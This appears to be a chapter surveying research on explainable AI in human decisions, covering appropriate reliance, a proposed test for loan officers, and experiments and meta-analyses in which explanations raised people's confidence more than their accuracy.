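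Many experiments measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation. A related measure is *appropriate reliance*, which usually means following the model when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, note that other researchers use the term for trusting the model more when it is correct, or for betting on whichever prediction is better, one's own or the model's. Two studies can therefore agree on what people did but reach opposite conclusions about reliance.

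Their main argument is that an experiment can't show that people decide badly unless it gives them enough information to work out the best decision. Suppose a study asks people to approve or refuse an applicant who has an 85% chance of repaying. The lender earns $100 if she repays and loses $900 if she doesn't. The expected result of approving her is

*0.85 × $100 − 0.15 × $900 = −$50*

so refusal is the best decision, even though she will probably repay. If the researchers compare decisions only with what borrowers later did, they will count this refusal as a mistake 85% of the time. If they never mention the $100 and the $900, a participant who treats both errors as equally bad will approve her, and there is nothing irrational about that.

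Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on decisions with AI, published from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 evaluated people's decisions, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in them. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one version of the task. In 25 of the 39, researchers paid participants by one rule and judged their answers by another.

The other experiments are still useful. If researchers randomly assign people to two screens and one group is more accurate, the screen probably caused the difference, but researchers can't conclude that the less accurate group was biased or careless. When participants do have enough information, researchers can also look for the source of a mistake. People may start with the wrong idea of how common defaults are, misread the display, give it too much or too little weight, or judge the risk correctly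 and still choose the wrong action.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) recommends calculating the best achievable result before running an experiment. In its chest X-ray example, using the available information perfectly would improve the decision score by roughly a quarter compared with ignoring it. If the possible gain were close to zero, a study that found no benefit would provide little evidence about the explanation.

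They also prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the model's output can't improve the decisions of a perfectly rational person who already has both, though it can still help real people. If decision quality were the only measure, the explanation would have no value for a perfectly rational loan officer, even though a refused applicant would still want her to explain the refusal. An officer can also make the right decision for a false reason. For example, she might refuse an applicant because of his income when his heavy debts, not his income, counted against him.

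### Asking people whether they understood

Asking users for their opinions is much easier than testing whether they can state a correct reason. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants rated statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), one participant called an explanation "very helpful but hard to trust", so researchers should at least ask about helpfulness and trust separately.

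Users' ratings of an explanation, or of their own understanding, are a poor substitute for a test. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations led people to rate their understanding more highly but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output. For the income model, a combination of several explanations received the second-highest rating, 5.1 out of 7, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

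### Collecting and scoring reasons

The direct approach is to ask people for the reason and check their answer. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a study with a similar test, in which participants had to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis and say how they would explain the result.

Clinicians already use a similar method with patients, called *teach-back*. A doctor asks the patient to repeat her advice in his own words, and explains it again if he gets it wrong. A supervisor could likewise play the applicant and ask the loan officer why the lender refused the loan. But this only tests whether the officer understood the explanation he was given. He could accurately repeat a false one, so the supervisor also needs a reliable record of what the model calculated.

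Lists of factors are fairly easy to score. DeYoung and colleagues measure how far the passages that software selects overlap with those that people marked, and a lender could do the reverse by scoring an officer's factors against the model's. If the model has four main reasons for a refusal and the officer names three factors, two of them among the four, her *precision* is 2/3, the share of her factors that are correct, and her *recall* is 2/4, the share of the model's reasons that she found. She would get the same scores if she named the right factors but got their direction wrong, so someone still has to read what she wrote.

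The reader also has to know what the officer was trying to explain. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that nobody can evaluate an account of a decision without first specifying what it is meant to explain. For example, "Her debts worry me" may correctly explain why the officer refused but not why the model recommended refusal.

### A test for the loan officer

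The following design is an illustration assembled from these methods, and nobody has tried it in this form.

1. The lender prepares 20 files with supporting documents. In five of them it plants a wrong input that the documents contradict. For example, our applicant's file records two late payments, but her bank statements show only one.
2. It randomly divides its officers into two groups. One sees the score and the recommendation, and the other also sees the table of contributions.
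3. Each officer makes a decision and answers two questions in her own words: "Why did the model recommend this?" and "Why did you decide as you did?"
4. The software hides the table and asks her to predict the result for a slightly different applicant, since she could have copied her first answer from the screen.
5. Two raters score her written answers. They know how the scorecard works but not which screen she saw.

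The raters give 0 to 2 points for each of three qualities: whether the reason matches the model, whether it is specific to the applicant, and whether it is relevant to repayment. They also record whether the officer found the wrong input. Here is how they might score four answers about our applicant:

| Officer's answer | Match | Specificity | Relevance | Found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She doesn't meet our standards." | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
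| "Her income is too low." | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| "Compared with people who just passed, she lost most points for her two late payments." | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| The same, plus: "Late payments can mean trouble with instalments. But her statements show only one, so she should pass." | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The lender shouldn't add these scores together, because the third answer earns five of the six points even though the officer who wrote it would refuse an applicant over a payment she never missed.

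Raters may disagree, especially about relevance. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two raters agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.7. DeYoung and colleagues' annotators reached between 0.62 and 0.85 when marking evidence, depending on the data set. A much lower value would mean the lender has to define its criteria more clearly before comparing the screens.

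To meet the standard that Hullman and colleagues set, the lender should tell officers how it will score them, what each kind of wrong decision costs, and how many files contain a mistake. Telling them how many files contain a mistake makes the test less realistic, because officers don't normally get such a warning. The lender could warn only half of them and see how often the others notice a mistake, but it shouldn't conclude that those who missed one were careless. It should also give the files to an experienced officer with the full scorecard and plenty of time, to check that someone can find every planted mistake.

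Officers who see the table of contributions may match the model more often but find fewer wrong inputs, just as the hospital staff spent less time looking at the shift plan when the software gave them reasons. If the lender measured only the match, it would adopt the screen without noticing that officers were missing more wrong inputs.

An officer may also think of a well-written reason only after deciding. Suppose most officers who see our applicant's score refuse her, and write that they did so because of her debt and would have refused her without seeing the score. The lender can give the same file, without the score or the recommendation, to other officers, much as researchers test language models by adding or removing a hint. If most of those officers approve her, the first group probably refused her because of the score.

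## What experiments show about decisions made with explanations

Nobody has run the loan officer's test yet, but researchers have often compared people who see a model's explanation with people who see only its output. Most of these experiments measure whether the explanation improves decisions. On average it helps very little, and it can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

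### Fraud reviewers and eight kinds of explanation

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people complete 3,735 reviews of cases, with and without explanations. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from five data sets, which covered card payments from a real fraud-detection system, credit (two sets), incomes, and health in pregnancy. The researchers trained two models on each data set, a logistic regression model and a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees.

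The screen always showed the model's score and the raw data. Except in the control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four largest Shapley contributions and reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing.

The researchers tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when the software treats it as unknown. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, if someone felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 means they would feel that way in about 51% of cases with one. The first two columns of results compare each version with giving no explanation, and the last compares it with the average explanation.

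| What stands in for an unknown feature | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
| A random value from the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from another real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a different real case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
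| Values from an altered case with another result | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but the three in bold raised confidence substantially. The version based on similar cases raised it most, even though it can give a feature the model never used, such as the age of an applicant's car, as a reason for the recommendation. The five professionals were about as accurate as everyone else.

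Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Higher confidence is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that participants accepted more wrong recommendations. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the margin of error for the version with the highest odds ratio would include accuracies from about 76% to 87%, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain.

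The researchers also checked whether standard automatic tests could predict which explanations people would find clear. The version that uses zero did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. The last version in the table concentrated its contributions on the fewest features. Many researchers expect this to make an explanation easier to read, but participants found it confusing too. Across individual cases, greater concentration was associated with lower confidence. Even a test that predicted confidence well would have been a poor guide to usefulness, because the explanations that raised confidence didn't improve decisions.

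### Twenty-seven articles together

A single experiment with 37 people can't settle the question. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. Because the experiments used different tasks, he expressed each result as a standardised difference,

*(average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation*

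and averaged these, giving more weight to the more precise results.

| Comparison | Participants | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Model with explanations, against model alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first comparison mostly measures the value of having a model. The second isolates the effect of the explanation, which is tiny. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than one with only the model's output about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

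Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as an unclear method of assigning participants to groups or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The average difference was 0.28 in high-risk studies and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07 and no longer significant.

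The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was limited to nine articles and found no significant benefit from adding explanations over showing the prediction alone.

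Haag's result gives a lender little reason to expect that adding explanations will improve decisions. But Haag looked only at accuracy in tasks where people chose between fixed options, so the result doesn't show whether the lender's officers will give applicants more accurate reasons.

### Following the model into its mistakes

An average close to zero can hide two opposite effects, because an explanation that persuades people to follow the model helps when the model is right and harms when it is wrong. Earlier experiments found signs of this.

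In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of linear models. Some participants saw how the model calculated its estimate and others saw only the result. People who saw a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. Those who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This casts some doubt on Rudin's argument that a judge would notice what a readable score leaves out, since people who study a model's arithmetic may pay less attention to what is unusual about the case.

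Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, including classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. A person and a model with different weaknesses could do better together than either alone. But explanations didn't improve their joint accuracy beyond what people gained from seeing how confident the model was. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

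Professional training doesn't necessarily keep people from being misled by a biased model, even when its predictions are explained. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) gave hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them for the cause. A standard model's predictions improved their diagnoses, and a deliberately biased model's predictions made them worse. Adding heat maps of the image areas behind the biased model's predictions didn't significantly reduce the harm, although heat maps are supposed to help doctors see when a model is relying on the wrong part of the image.

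*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were and found no meaningful improvement in average accuracy. People relied on the predictions more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. They also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more.

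A similar experiment shows that a striking result can rest on inconclusive evidence. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues revealed a model's prediction and its explanation at separate stages to measure the effect of each. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision that dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

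*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), as the paper is now titled, argues that the best kind of support depends on the task. A p-value of 0.055 doesn't show that the explanations were harmless. A lender would have good reason to compare a plain probability with a written explanation in a test with its own officers, but not to assume that the probability will double the number of errors they catch.

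### Experiments in which explanations helped

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking advice against its benefits. They tested this with mazes. Finding the way through a hard maze takes much longer than following a marked route to see if it runs into a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard enough for this saving to matter. They made little difference with easy mazes, which participants could solve about as easily as they could check the explanation.

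Visual inspection can offer the same saving. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments in which specialists in manufacturing and medicine did realistic inspection tasks with either a model's prediction alone or the prediction and a heat map. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. The specialists did better with the heat maps, probably because an inspector can look at a highlighted spot on a product and judge for herself whether it is a defect.

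Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians also had heat maps, but the maps didn't protect them from biased models. The two results are compatible. An inspector can recognise a scratch when a heat map directs her to it, but a heat map that highlights the wrong part of a chest X-ray helps only if the doctor asks why the model relied on that area.

Explanations may also help professionals judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, specialists made a series of predictions for money and could hand any of them over to a model. Those who first received an explanation of the model's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. For a lender, that would mean fewer wrong decisions. But a loan officer who hands over a case because she knows she is bad at such cases still has to give the applicant a reason for the result, which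 knowing her own limits doesn't provide.

Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions made people more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. With cognitive forcing, by contrast, people with a high need for cognition benefited more. A lender therefore can't assume that its most thoughtful officers are safe from a bad explanation, because they may put their effort into making sense of it.

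### What a person needs to catch an error

These results look less contradictory once we ask how an explanation could expose a mistake. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, analyse this with two functions. For a case *x*, the correct answer is *f(x)* and the model's answer is *g(x)*, so the model is wrong when

*f(x) ≠ g(x)*

An explanation is calculated from the model, so a person can learn from it how the model behaves. To recognise an error, however, she has to compare the model's output with the correct answer. The explanation contains no independent information about the correct answer, so she has to supply that herself. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that unless we assume people know something about the task, explanations can help them predict the model's output but can't help them recognise its errors.

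For example, a doctor who reads that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk score sees a mistake, whereas a clerk without medical training doesn't.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled what participants saw of the model. Participants agreed with the model's predictions more often when they couldn't use their knowledge of the task. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments support their theory but don't directly prove it. The second finding is a reason for caution, because intuitions can be wrong. A loan officer who believes that self-employed people are unreliable will readily accept a refusal explained by self-employment, even if the model has misjudged the applicant.

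*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, summarises related research. Non-experts are more likely to rely too much on a model because they are less able to judge whether its answer is correct. Misleading pictures often persuade people more than mistakes in text do, and wrong pictures and wrong text can reinforce each other. But if the two conflict, people are more likely to question the recommendation. A designer who makes every part of the screen support the same conclusion may therefore remove a useful warning.

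Knowledge isn't enough if checking takes too long, or if the explanation doesn't point to the error. A simple inequality brings these conditions together. It is worth checking an explanation if

*q × p × L > c*

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *q* the share of errors that the check would reveal, and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose a lender's model is wrong in 5% of cases, a wrong decision costs $300, and an officer's time costs $40 an hour. The expected loss from following the model is $15 per case. Redoing the whole assessment takes half an hour and costs $20, so it isn't worthwhile even if it reveals every error. Comparing the late payments with a bank statement takes two minutes and costs $1.33, so it is worthwhile if it reveals at least 9% of the errors.

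An explanation helps when it lowers *c* or raises *q* by showing the officer where to look. It does harm when it makes her underestimate *p*, which persuasive text can do without giving her anything to check.

Here is how the conditions apply to some of the earlier examples:

| What the explanation names | Cost of checking | Knowledge needed | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two late payments, one recorded by mistake | Minutes with a bank statement | How to read the statement | Yes |
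| Asthma as a sign of low risk | Almost none | That asthma is dangerous | Yes |
| Bone spurs, when a hospital's tag also raised the grade | A look at the X-ray | How to recognise a spur | No, because the spurs are there |
| "Payment history", when missing dates count as 0 months | Minutes with the file | How the database stores dates | Only if the officer opens the rows |

The third case is the most dangerous because checking the spurs can make the radiologist more confident in a grade that is partly wrong. The hospital has to find faults like this by testing the model on many cases.

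### Defending a decision nobody examined

A loan officer who sees only a score and always accepts the model's recommendation has little to say when an applicant asks why. If the lender gives her a table showing how much each factor contributed to the score, she can answer, "Compared with people who only just qualified, you lost the most points on late payments." That answer is accurate, specific and fluent, but she can give it without opening the applicant's file, so the explanation can make an unexamined decision easier to defend.

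There is indirect evidence that this happens. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw written reasons were less likely to open all the documents, and in Rollwagen and colleagues' study, the hospital staff looked less at the shift plan. The fraud-review experiment shows that confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. But its participants never had to defend a decision to anyone, so it can't show whether they would have repeated the reason codes as their own.

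One possible remedy is to hold people accountable for how they decide. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review that predates today's explanation methods, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and has views they can't guess. If people learn that they must justify a decision only after committing to it, they tend to look for arguments that support it.

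In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants do a simulated flying task with a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions followed wrong advice and missed unreported problems less often.

The flying task had no explanations that participants could repeat, so we should be careful about applying the result to loan officers. A ready-made reason could weaken the effect, because an officer who expects to be questioned can prepare by memorising the table. The earlier research does suggest what a lender should ask, though:

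- "Why did you refuse her?" invites the officer to repeat the table.
- "Which late payments did you check, and against what?" can only be answered by someone who opened the file.
- "What would have changed your mind?" requires her to have considered another decision.

The lender should ask these questions about a random sample of decisions. If it asks only officers who override the model, following the model becomes the easiest decision to defend. The reviewer should also judge an officer's checks separately from the loan's outcome, since a careful officer will sometimes approve a borrower who later stops paying.

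### What explanations do for the people affected

The applicant doesn't make the decision, so researchers ask instead whether she understands it, thinks it is fair, and will challenge it.

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

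| Average rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These differences are large, given that the explanations were only a few lines long. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling they were treated with respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. The general description of how the AI worked reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did, even though it contained less information about their own case.

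The press release presents the lower intention to appeal as a sign of greater legitimacy. Discouraging appeals would be good if the ruling were correct, but would harm the person if it were wrong, and the reported figures don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones. Our refused applicant, whose bank had recorded a late payment by mistake, needs an explanation that makes her more likely to complain. A better experiment would include some rulings with a mistake that participants could find, and measure whether the explanation increased appeals against those rulings in particular.

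More explanation doesn't always increase acceptance. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article, describes an experiment by researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia. The experiment, which involved 1,107 delivery riders, tested explanations of fines imposed by an AI system. Each explanation either stated only what had happened or added how the rider could have avoided the fine. It also either gave details of the rider's own delivery, such as a delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, or stated the general rule about late deliveries.

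Riders accepted the fine more readily when they learned how they could have avoided it or when they saw their own details. When they got both, they resisted the decision. The researchers think the riders had too much to process at once.

This matters for the loan officer because the sentence "With one fewer late payment, you would have reached the 80 points you needed" combines the applicant's own details with a way to get a different result. One short sentence may not overload anyone, but the lender should test it on applicants before putting it in every letter. The lender shouldn't replace it with a vague general rule just because people complain less about the rule.

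Explanations also affect how people compare AI judges with human ones. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Giving people a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap. A hearing gives the person a chance to correct the facts, which an explanation alone doesn't do.

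Opinions about imagined rulings may not match how people react when they lose a real case, with money or custody of a child at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (July 2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose own cases had involved AI. Existing evaluations mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.
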